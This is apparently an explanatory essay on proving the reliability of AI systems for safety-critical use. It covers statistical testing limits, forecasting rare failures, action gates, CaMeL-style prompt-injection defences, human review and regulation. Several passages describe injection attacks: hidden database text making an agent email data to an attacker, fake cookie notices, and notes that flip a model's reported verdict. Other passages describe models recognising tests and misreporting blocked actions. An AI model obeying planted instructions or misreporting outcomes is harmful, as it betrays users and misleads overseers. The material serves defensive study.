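Ray proves that a developer who knows the most an attack can raise the miss rate can restore the guarantee by calibrating to a lower target. For a single action with a 5 percent limit on the miss rate, the target would be 3 percent if an attack can add at most 2 percentage points. If an attack can add 20 points, no target is low enough. The guarantee needs a proven maximum, which testing attacks can't provide because an untested attack may raise the miss rate more.

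## Can testing show that failures are rare enough for safety-critical use?

A hospital without a proof or a certificate it trusts can still run the system many times and count the failures, and the best possible result is zero.

### What a clean run of tests proves

If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, every p for which that chance is below 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit of

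p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning, in 1983, that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk.

Kaur (2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A model that refuses all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, could still comply with up to 0.57 percent of such requests, or 5,700 in a million. To show that fewer than one answer in a million is harmful, a tester needs three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the same claim needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

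Kaur uses this arithmetic to defend benchmarks as well as to criticise them. A clean run of 520 prompts is strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent, because such a run is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. It barely helps to distinguish 0.05 percent from 0.1 percent, because it is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

### A billion hours without a failure

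Engineers met this problem when computers took over control of aircraft and trains. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) lists some requirements of the time. Civil airliners had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. A safety processor for urban trains had to fail less than once in a trillion hours, and a computer for American air traffic control could be unavailable for only three seconds a year.

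The airliner figure is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But under the rule of three, showing by testing that a system meets the figure would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. For the train processor, it would take 340 million years.

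Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what a reasonable observer should expect after a clean test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the software runs for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the software has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. For even odds of running a billion hours without a failure, the test must also run for a billion hours without one. Someone who already has good reason to trust the software can accept a shorter test, but most of their confidence then comes from that earlier trust.

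Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time as engineers removed faults. The total testing needed rose from 22 to 70 times that mean, because testing finds the common faults first and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a worse fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long run without failure.

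Two NASA engineers came to the same conclusion that year. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to show one failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years. They also calculated how the time depends on how often the system has to respond, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second:

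| Inputs the system handles | Expected time to the first failure in testing |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

A system that makes few decisions is therefore testable in principle if each test is quick. Butler and Finelli regarded such systems as exceptions. They also pointed out that someone has to check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

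### What other evidence adds

A supplier can also point to a good record with earlier products. If a development method has met its target on all n previous projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success on the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that observer should still give the next product a one-in-twelve chance of falling short, even if the projects are alike. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but they described the gain as "not a dramatic improvement".

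Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt shifted to the software that runs the tests and the method for checking each result. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for its predecessor two decades earlier.

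Littlewood and Strigini also said that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. They rejected a common reading of their work, that a fixed figure such as one in 10,000 is the limit for every system. They had come to give more weight to what they call the probability of perfection, the probability that a program has no faults at all. Careful design and formal proof are evidence of this, rather than of a particular low failure rate. This kind of argument suits a short program such as Frost's pattern monitor. It gives little support to a language model that samples freely, since every token remains possible at every step.

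### What changes with a language model

In one respect, a language model is easier to test than a flight controller. Developers can run thousands of copies at once, and they can state the requirement per answer instead of per hour. If an answer takes 12 seconds to write, 1,000 copies can produce three million answers in ten hours. But at one minute per answer, a person would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to check them all.

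Developers therefore use automated graders, which make mistakes. If a grader catches a share s of the failures and flags none in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(s × n). A grader that catches 80 percent would need 3.75 million trials to support the one-in-a-million claim. This correction works only if the developer knows s for the failures that matter, which are too rare to supply many examples. If the grader never flags "0.4 g" as an overdose, running more trials will not reveal that error. False alarms also take time to check. In 3 million trials, a grader that wrongly flags one answer in 1,000 would send 3,000 harmless answers to human reviewers.

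The rule of three also assumes that the test requests resemble those in actual use, but nobody can list everything that people will ask a chatbot. Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The chance was 19 percent for whichever of 25 ordinary rewordings was most likely to produce a harmful answer.

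Even a perfect sample of today's requests goes out of date. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied several successive OpenAI models in ChatGPT. The rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI's adjustments to the product caused some of that variation. A clean record also applies only to the model that was tested, so replacing the model restarts the test, much as repairing ordinary software does.

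Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2 at work to another copy of the model and asked it whether each came from an evaluation. It identified at least 98.9 percent of those from traditional tests, and wrongly labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests. A tester who sees no failures in recognisable tests therefore cannot assume there will be none elsewhere.

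Published results often omit information needed to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. One OpenAI result gives the number of repeated runs of a single task, and one Anthropic result gives the number of tasks, each with up to 30 attempts. Neither number can be used as n in the formula, and a result reported only as "0%" may be a small number rounded down.

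When an agent makes many attempts, even a complete test record can support different conclusions, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Evaluators often divide a dangerous task into milestones and test the agent from just before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers four milestones with ten failed attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, then with 97.5 percent confidence, its chance of finishing the whole task within 169 attempts is at most 1 percent. If the agent keeps its progress, that limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than it was in the test, which the test cannot check.

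### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test that records only "harmful" or "harmless" discards information, because some prompts come much closer than others to producing a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures that have not yet occurred:

1. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
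2. They take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. They fit a curve to how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts, then extend it to the number expected in use.

The curve is a power law in the logarithm of the probability. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and under the power law it should shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2 percent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

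Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of rare failures on Claude models from 2024, mostly by predicting the probability that a model would output a specific sentence containing dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent were within a factor of ten, and 34 percent of all forecasts were too low. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, used prompts from the same source, and included no attacker who adapted to the model.

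Repeated sampling takes many samples to estimate how likely a prompt is to cause a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes sampling from an unsafe version of the model instead, which needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can measure probabilities near one in 10,000 with 500 samples. This method requires access to the model's weights. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics to the same problem.

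Testers can also save effort by focusing on the inputs where failures cluster. Showing that a failure rate is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without a failure, but measuring a rate of that size to within about 10 percent takes around ten million. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, studied school mathematics problems in which a program varied the names and numbers. On one problem, 82 percent of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method learns which values cause trouble, tests those more often, and gives failures on them less weight to compensate. For example, a failure on a value tested ten times as often as it normally occurs counts as a tenth of a failure. This cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. It also showed that two models, both more than 99.9 percent accurate, differed in failure rate by a factor of 2.4. However,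 these problems have known answers and a fixed list of possible inputs, unlike the questions a hospital would ask.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4. Its prompts are artificial sequences of tokens built with the help of a second model, and changing that second model changed the estimates substantially. The paper presents the results as a common measure for comparing models and warns against reading them as failure rates in use.

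Williams and colleagues tested a model under the conditions closest to real use. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had the new model write its own. From these answers they predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which they then compared with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84 percent of cases. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts also cover, the method was right in 92 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for those tests.

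The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The method predicted that the model would pass off a calculation as a web search 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. Assuming that nothing would change from the previous model was about as accurate overall, because many of the rates stayed much the same. The method also mostly can't detect rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

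### When someone is looking for the failure

All these forecasts concern requests that are not aimed at the system's weaknesses. For uses that include attacks, Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use, α × σ × λ, where α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is their chance of success, and λ is the minimum loss from each success. The bound holds as long as no use has a negative loss.

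Suppose one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in 100 succeeds, and each success costs $10 million. Attacks then cause one failure in ten million uses, well within a target of one in a million, but the expected loss from them is at least $1 per use. Ordinary mistakes that occur once in a million uses and cost $1,000 each would add a tenth of a cent per use.

Three million representative trials would include about 30 attacks, and there is a 74 percent chance that none of them would succeed, so the tester would probably see nothing wrong. If someone then published an attack method that works half the time, the expected loss would rise to $50 per use without any change to the system.

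The three quantities in the formula are assumptions, and σ is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how hard people try. Red-teaming can help. In Kaur's example, an attack campaign would break an unsafe system 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1 percent. But the evaluator has to know how often the campaign would break an unsafe system of the same kind, and a team can easily overestimate its own skill. Outside experts broke one version of Anthropic's classifiers after participants in the company's reward programme had failed.

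A sound guard makes σ zero for the rule it enforces, no matter how ingenious the attacker is. Amer and colleagues add that a particular attacker's failure to get through does not show that the guard is sound.

### The comparison with people and ordinary software

Hospitals let nurses read out doses without first asking for a proof, and passengers fly in aircraft controlled by software whose failure rate nobody has demonstrated. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini discuss set no numerical limit for software errors because its drafters had no method they trusted for estimating them, so they asked for good engineering practice instead. Demanding more of a language model may therefore seem unfair.

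This is a good argument when the model would replace something that fails fairly often. Littlewood and Strigini themselves suggest that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because surgeons make mistakes too. If a hospital's staff misstate one dose in 1,000, then 3,000 representative answers without an error would show, with 95 percent confidence, that an assistant does at least as well. A hospital can run that test. Requiring no more than one error in a billion would exclude an assistant that made fewer errors than the staff it helped.

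The argument is weaker when mistakes are correlated. Nurses in different hospitals make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch them. A model that mishandles one drug, as one of Kim and colleagues' models mishandled 2/7, will tend to do so in every hospital that uses it until someone notices. Even if its average error rate matched that of the staff, it could harm many patients at once. An attack that works on one copy of the model will usually work on the others.

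Much of engineers' trust in ordinary software comes from long use. American telephone switches reportedly had three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but engineers knew this from operating many copies, not from tests before release. Engineers also try to change a trusted design as little as possible. A provider that replaces its model every few months loses most of the evidence from past use.

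Some industries avoid needing software to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidance of the time told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that required more protection needed a separate safety mechanism. Two mechanisms that each failed once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million only if their failures were independent, and experiments found that separately written programs often failed on the same difficult inputs. For the same reason, a developer who puts two guards in series cannot just multiply their miss rates to get the combined rate, especially if both were trained on similar examples.

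## How should consequential systems be built and deployed, given these limits?

Developers can protect an AI system the way engineers protect a nuclear plant, by adding a separate, simpler mechanism. They can apply the deterministic guarantee to the system's actions, such as paying money or deleting a record, and accept a measured error rate for its text. The text can then stream to the user while each action waits for a check.

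### A gate on actions

Stopping a program when it tries to delete a patient record is much easier than predicting the deletion from its code. Amer and colleagues describe a monitor that holds a list of forbidden actions. It checks each action before the running program takes it and stops the program if the action is on the list. The monitor is exact because it blocks every listed action and stops a program only when it attempts one.

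This works only if the list names every harmful action and the monitor can see and stop everything the program does. Either condition can fail in a hospital. An assistant with a second connection to the database bypasses the monitor. If the list contains only "delete", a program can still erase a record by overwriting every field with blanks. Amer and colleagues point out that some programs perform only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, but cause harm through what they write.

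Listing the permitted actions is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because a forgotten entry then causes a false alarm instead of a lost record.

### An assistant that sends email and money

Suppose such a gate limits Ray's payments assistant to $1,000 per recipient per day, and the assistant has already sent a supplier $800. The gate keeps its own running total, so if the assistant proposes another $300, the gate calculates a total of $1,100 and blocks the transfer. The gate would have allowed a $200 transfer. It applies the cap even if someone has manipulated the assistant into proposing the payment. But the gate must get the date from a clock that the assistant cannot set, because otherwise the assistant could reset the total by changing the date.

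To apply the rule against sending anything after the user revokes access, a gate only has to store whether the user has revoked it. Both rules are safety properties that an automaton can track, so by Ray's theorem a gate can enforce them exactly.

Ray's remaining rule, against emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list, depends on a fallible judge of what counts as personal data. A company could accept that judge's measured error rate, or it could forbid all email to unlisted recipients. The gate can enforce the stricter rule exactly, because the rule doesn't depend on what the email contains. The assistant then can't write to a new plumber, for example, but the company knows exactly which emails the rule blocks.

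Someone might also write a rule that can never block anything by mistake, such as one that requires a total to be both above $1,000 and below $500. Ray proves that no program can detect every such rule if rules may use two counters that go down as well as up and can be tested for zero. If counters only increase and each rule compares a single counter with a fixed limit, a program can always determine whether a rule can block anything, given a few further restrictions. Caps, quotas and revocation can all be written within these restrictions, so a company loses little by accepting them.

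### Keeping instructions apart from data

A spending cap limits the damage from an unwanted payment but doesn't prevent the payment. An agent that reads a webpage or an email may follow instructions that an attacker has planted there, which is called prompt injection.

A model acting as judge may fail to distinguish a user's instructions from instructions that came from elsewhere. Ray built 123 pairs of identical actions, where the user had given the instruction in one case and it came from text returned by a tool in the other. A judge with seven billion parameters gave the unauthorised action the higher risk score in about 97 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. A judge with three billion parameters did so in 56 percent, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

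CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has ordinary software record the source instead. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a message channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but none of the messages, and writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send him the text.
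2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call.

If one of the messages contains the words "delete all files", the files are not deleted, because the model that writes the program never reads the messages. An attacker can still change a value, for example by posting a false address for Bob. The program will use that address unless a policy requires addresses to come from a trusted source.

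*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, while completing a comparable share of tasks. However, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policies halves its utility on the benchmark's banking tasks.

Garby and colleagues also found ways for secrets to leak despite the labels. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich", clears it only if the account balance is low, and sends an email if the flag is still set. When the balance is high, the clearing step never runs, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret, and the email reveals that the balance is high. Their alternative is a small programming language with a machine-checked proof about how information can flow through any program written in it. An agent built in this language matched CaMeL's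 utility without policy checks and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. The two failures are compatible with the proof, which limits how information flows but does not guarantee that every action is the one the user wanted.

The protection can also disappear when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asked a team of three agents, each running CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. They had hidden text in the applicant database that told the agents to email the data to an outside address. The agent that queried the database and the one that coordinated the work both treated this text as data. But the coordinator pasted the summary, which included the hidden text, into its request to the third agent, which took the whole request as its user's instruction. The third agent's program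 sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to the attacker.

The remedy is to give agents separate channels for instructions and data. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The channels made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

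Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because a planner that must not see untrusted content cannot see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for whatever might appear. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models.

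This design guarantees that the agent takes only actions in the plan, but not that it takes the right branch. If the plan includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, a fake notice inside an advertisement can lead the agent to click through to an attacker's site. Policies on labels are hard to apply here because the meaning of a click depends on what is under it. Foerster and colleagues therefore expect any defence against this attack to be probabilistic.

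Writing the whole plan first also allows it to be checked before any action runs. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of steps and branches, then checks every path against a set of rules. One rule forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval from the incident-response team. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the model tries to repair the plan.

A checker that sees the whole plan can cover some rules that a gate cannot enforce, such as Ray's rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. It can reject a plan if a payment has no confirmation after it, but the confirmation may still fail when the plan runs. CaMeLoT also rejects some safe plans, because it assumes that a loop could repeat any number of times.

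### Reporting the result without the model

When a gate blocks a transfer, the assistant may still tell the user that the money was sent. Huang and Deng (2026) studied a similar problem in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*. In their tests, a solver program answered a yes-or-no logic question, a second program checked the answer, and a language model reported it to the user. The researchers planted misleading text in the model's input, such as a note that the result was out of date.

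Five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters gave the opposite of the verified result in 61 percent of answers when attacked through notes, and almost never without an attack. A prompt warning that the notes were untrusted reduced the rate to 14 percent, but a note written to defeat that warning raised it to 43 percent. In more than half of the reversed answers, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then gave the opposite conclusion. A monitor that only compared the solver's verdict with the model's restatement of it would have approved those answers.

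To prevent this, the application can work out the conclusion from the verdict and show that instead of the model's statement. Huang and Deng prove that the attack then cannot succeed, provided the verdict is correct and the logical formula matches the user's question. They tested small models, so the 61 percent figure is weak evidence about the best current systems, but the proof holds for any model.

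In the payments assistant, the line "Transfer blocked: daily limit reached" should therefore come from the gate's own record. The dose assistant can show the maximum dose directly from the hospital's table. Any commentary the model adds may contradict the line above it, so a cautious developer would leave it out or limit it to matters nobody will act on.

### When the words do the harm

None of this helps a patient who reads a wrong dose and takes it, because the system can't block the patient from acting on what they read. Any check has to be done on the text itself before it is released.

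Sometimes the developer can move the check to a later action. Amer and colleagues note that exact enforcement is possible again if the violation is something the recipient does afterwards and a monitor observes that action. For example, if a nurse types the dose into an infusion pump, the pump can reject anything above the maximum, whatever the assistant wrote. Nothing similar exists for a tablet taken at home or a valve opened by hand.

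In such cases the hospital can restrict the model to approved text. Suppose its pharmacists write 500 passages, and the model can only output the number of one of them, which the application then displays. This guarantees that patients only read passages a pharmacist has approved, even if someone attacks the model. It adds almost no delay, because the model writes only a few tokens. But the model may still choose the wrong passage, such as the adult dose for a question about a child, and the hospital has to measure how often that happens. A heading such as "For adults only" on each passage would let some readers notice the mistake.

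If the questions are too varied for approved passages, the hospital can hold each answer until a person has reviewed it. If the answer is too urgent to wait for review and an error could be fatal, the remaining option is to avoid using the model for that purpose.

Withholding an answer can be dangerous as well. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, consider an agent that steers a car moving at a constant 10 metres a second towards an obstacle 26 metres away. If the obstacle is straight ahead and a guard blocks the agent's output, the car hits it in 2.6 seconds. They therefore built a guardrail that replaces an unsafe action with a better one. It relies on an estimate of

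V = max over strategies of (min over time of the margin to failure)

The margin might be the distance to the nearest obstacle, or the amount by which a bank balance exceeds the owner's living costs. If V is negative, no strategy can avoid failure, so the guardrail has to step in while V is still positive. Pandya and colleagues report that their guardrails kept agents out of simulated collisions and bankruptcies without spoiling their performance. However, the guardrail learns V by trial and error, so it is likely to prevent failure but offers no proof that it will.

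Systems that give written advice should show a fixed message in place of every blocked answer. For example, a patient who asks about an overdose should see the number of a poison line instead of an empty screen.

### What a human reviewer adds

A reviewer can notice things that a guard comparing numbers cannot, such as that the question was about a child or that the dose table is out of date. But reviewers are slow and make mistakes. If an assistant gives a million answers a month and each takes a minute to check, the hospital needs about 100 full-time reviewers. If a classifier sends them only the most worrying 1 percent, one reviewer is enough, but nobody checks the errors the classifier misses.

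Rare errors are also hard for people to catch. Someone who checks 400 answers a day, of which one in 1,000 is wrong, sees an error only every two or three days on average, and will be tempted to stop reading carefully. The hospital can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by adding known ones to the queue, and should treat the result like any other guard's miss rate.

Amer and colleagues argue that a person who merely approves each step does not provide responsible oversight. Reviewers need enough information and time to judge, and the authority to refuse. Blaming a reviewer after an accident does not show that the reviewer had any of these. Amer and colleagues cite experiments in which interfaces that made people think before accepting a suggestion reduced over-reliance, though users found these interfaces less pleasant and some benefited more than others.

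Huang and Deng think a person adds nothing by verifying a result that a solver has already verified. They would have the reviewer check that the formula given to the solver matches what the user asked. The hospital equivalent is to review the dose table and its exceptions instead of rereading comparisons that a program has already made correctly.

### Official guidance and the law

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including America's CISA, published guidance for operators of power grids, waterworks and other critical infrastructure. Their guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), covers the computers that control physical equipment. It advises that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there.

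The main reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone, and that it can invent plausible but false information that an operator then acts on. The agencies also warn that a model's accuracy can drift as the plant changes, that engineers may not be able to find out why it made a decision, and that its false alarms distract staff. Some control systems need answers faster than AI can give them.

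CISA and its partners accept some uses of AI in these plants. They note that operators typically use language models on the business side, sometimes with data exported from the control network, and recommend exporting that data without giving the AI a permanent connection back into the network. They want limits on AI that controls equipment without a person involved, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and the operator should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the process switches back. Staff have to keep practising manual operation, because skills fade when a machine does the work.

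The guidance is voluntary. Models have improved in the year since, and some concerns about reliability may now be weaker. But a plant needs a way to run without its AI, no matter how good the AI is.

Safety standards for AI are still being developed. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. According to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the published version is the second edition, and the third should appear in early 2027. A draft of the third edition from BSI, the British standards body, divides AI software into two classes. Engineers can develop and review class I software under existing safety standards. Class II software needs additional methods, for which the draft refers to a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

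That specification was still unfinished in 2026. The comment period on a committee draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed in April, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A technical report with the same main title, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), already offers guidance. Both documents cover using conventional software to protect a system that uses AI. The project page for the first part of the new specification, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, lists this separately from using AI inside the safety function itself. A transfer cap or a pump's dose limit is conventional protection of this kind, and it is far easier to justify than putting AI inside the safety function.

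European law requires adequate performance rather than perfection. Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and requires suppliers to state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires a design that lets people override the system and helps them stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017), software that counts as a medical device must perform repeatably and reliably, in line with its intended use, and limit the risk from a single fault.

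American law exempts some software that advises clinicians from the rules for medical devices. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. An assistant that advises patients directly does not qualify, which makes sense because patients are usually less able to spot a mistake.

### Regulating use, stating errors and demanding proof

Dhar and Sedoc (2026) argue in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* that hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible and that governments should regulate its uses instead. Their system DBOT uses several agents to value companies in the style of the finance professor Aswath Damodaran. About two-thirds of its valuations of a company fall within roughly 7 percent of their average, and Dhar and Sedoc say they would trust it much less if that figure were 30 percent. They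 want regulators to decide how much variation is acceptable for each use, with the finance industry's compliance rules as a model.

This is reasonable for stock valuations, since no list of forbidden actions can identify a bad estimate. It goes too far as a general claim, because a transfer cap is a hard guarantee that any competent developer can provide. Variation is also a poor measure of safety, because a model that answers "400 mg" every time shows no variation even if that dose is unsafe.

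Amer and colleagues agree that a rule banning outputs for their meaning or effect should instead set a tolerated error rate. The rule should state the rate, the kinds of use and attacker it covers, and who reviews the failures. For the dose assistant, it might allow one excessive dose per 10,000 answers to questions like last year's, require that paid attackers find no repeatable method in 1,000 hours, and require the chief pharmacist to investigate each failure. Such a rule is more useful than a promise of safe output because a supplier can be shown to have broken it.

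They also want suppliers to count the harm from blocking too much. Suppose a guard must block every forbidden text and pass every permitted text that someone might urgently need. If nobody can say in advance which texts those are, the guard must pass every permitted text. It then has to be exact, and for some rules no exact guard exists. A weaker requirement may be achievable, because several texts can meet the same need. For example, a guard that always lets the poison line's number through meets one such need without judging any medical advice.

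*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of a powerful AI system supply a mathematical model of how its outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the system meets the specification within that model. This requires much more than keeping failures to a tolerated rate, although the proof may limit the probability of harm instead of excluding it.

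Ray describes recent runtime guardrails as examples of this programme. The payments gate is about the simplest case, since its model of the world is a ledger. Garby and colleagues' machine-checked language is more ambitious because its proof covers agents that write and run their own code. Amer and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not count against such work because, as they point out, proving one operating-system kernel correct does not require a method for judging every possible program.

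The strongest objection concerns the model of the world that a proof relies on. A proof that advice about doses is safe would need a model that describes the patient's body and other medicines, and predicts what the patient will do after reading the answer. If the model is wrong about any of these, the patient can come to harm even if the proof is valid. The specification may be wrong too. Huang and Deng cite a study in which language models often wrote correct code alongside a specification that did not match the task. Proof is therefore most convincing where a short, complete description of the relevant world exists, as it does for account balances and file permissions. It is hard to see where such a description would come from for advice to patients.

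### Matching delivery to harm

How long a system should hold output before releasing it depends on how severe the harm would be and whether anyone can undo it. Severe harm may need less caution than it first seems if people can reverse it by means the model doesn't control. For example, a coding agent can work quickly on a copy of the files if it has no access to the originals.

| Use | Can someone undo the harm? | Severity | How to deliver the output | Guarantee to ask for |
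|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an internal memo | Yes | Low | Stream at once and check in parallel | Measured error rate |
| Editing company files | Yes, from a protected copy | High | Stream the words and confine edits to a working copy | Deterministic: the agent cannot alter the original |
| Answering customers about their accounts | No, once someone reads private data | Moderate | Hold each sentence until checks finish | Deterministic for fixed patterns such as card numbers; measured error rate for the rest |
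| Sending payments | Rarely | Moderate to high | Stream the words, hold each payment at a gate, and report the result from the gate's record | Deterministic for caps and revocation |
| Telling patients their dose | No | High | Show approved passages, or hold each answer for a pharmacist | Deterministic for the source of a passage; measured error rate for the choice of passage and for the pharmacist |
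| Deciding whether to shut down a dangerous plant | No | Catastrophic | Keep the language model out of the decision | The assurance that safety standards require of a conventional protection system |
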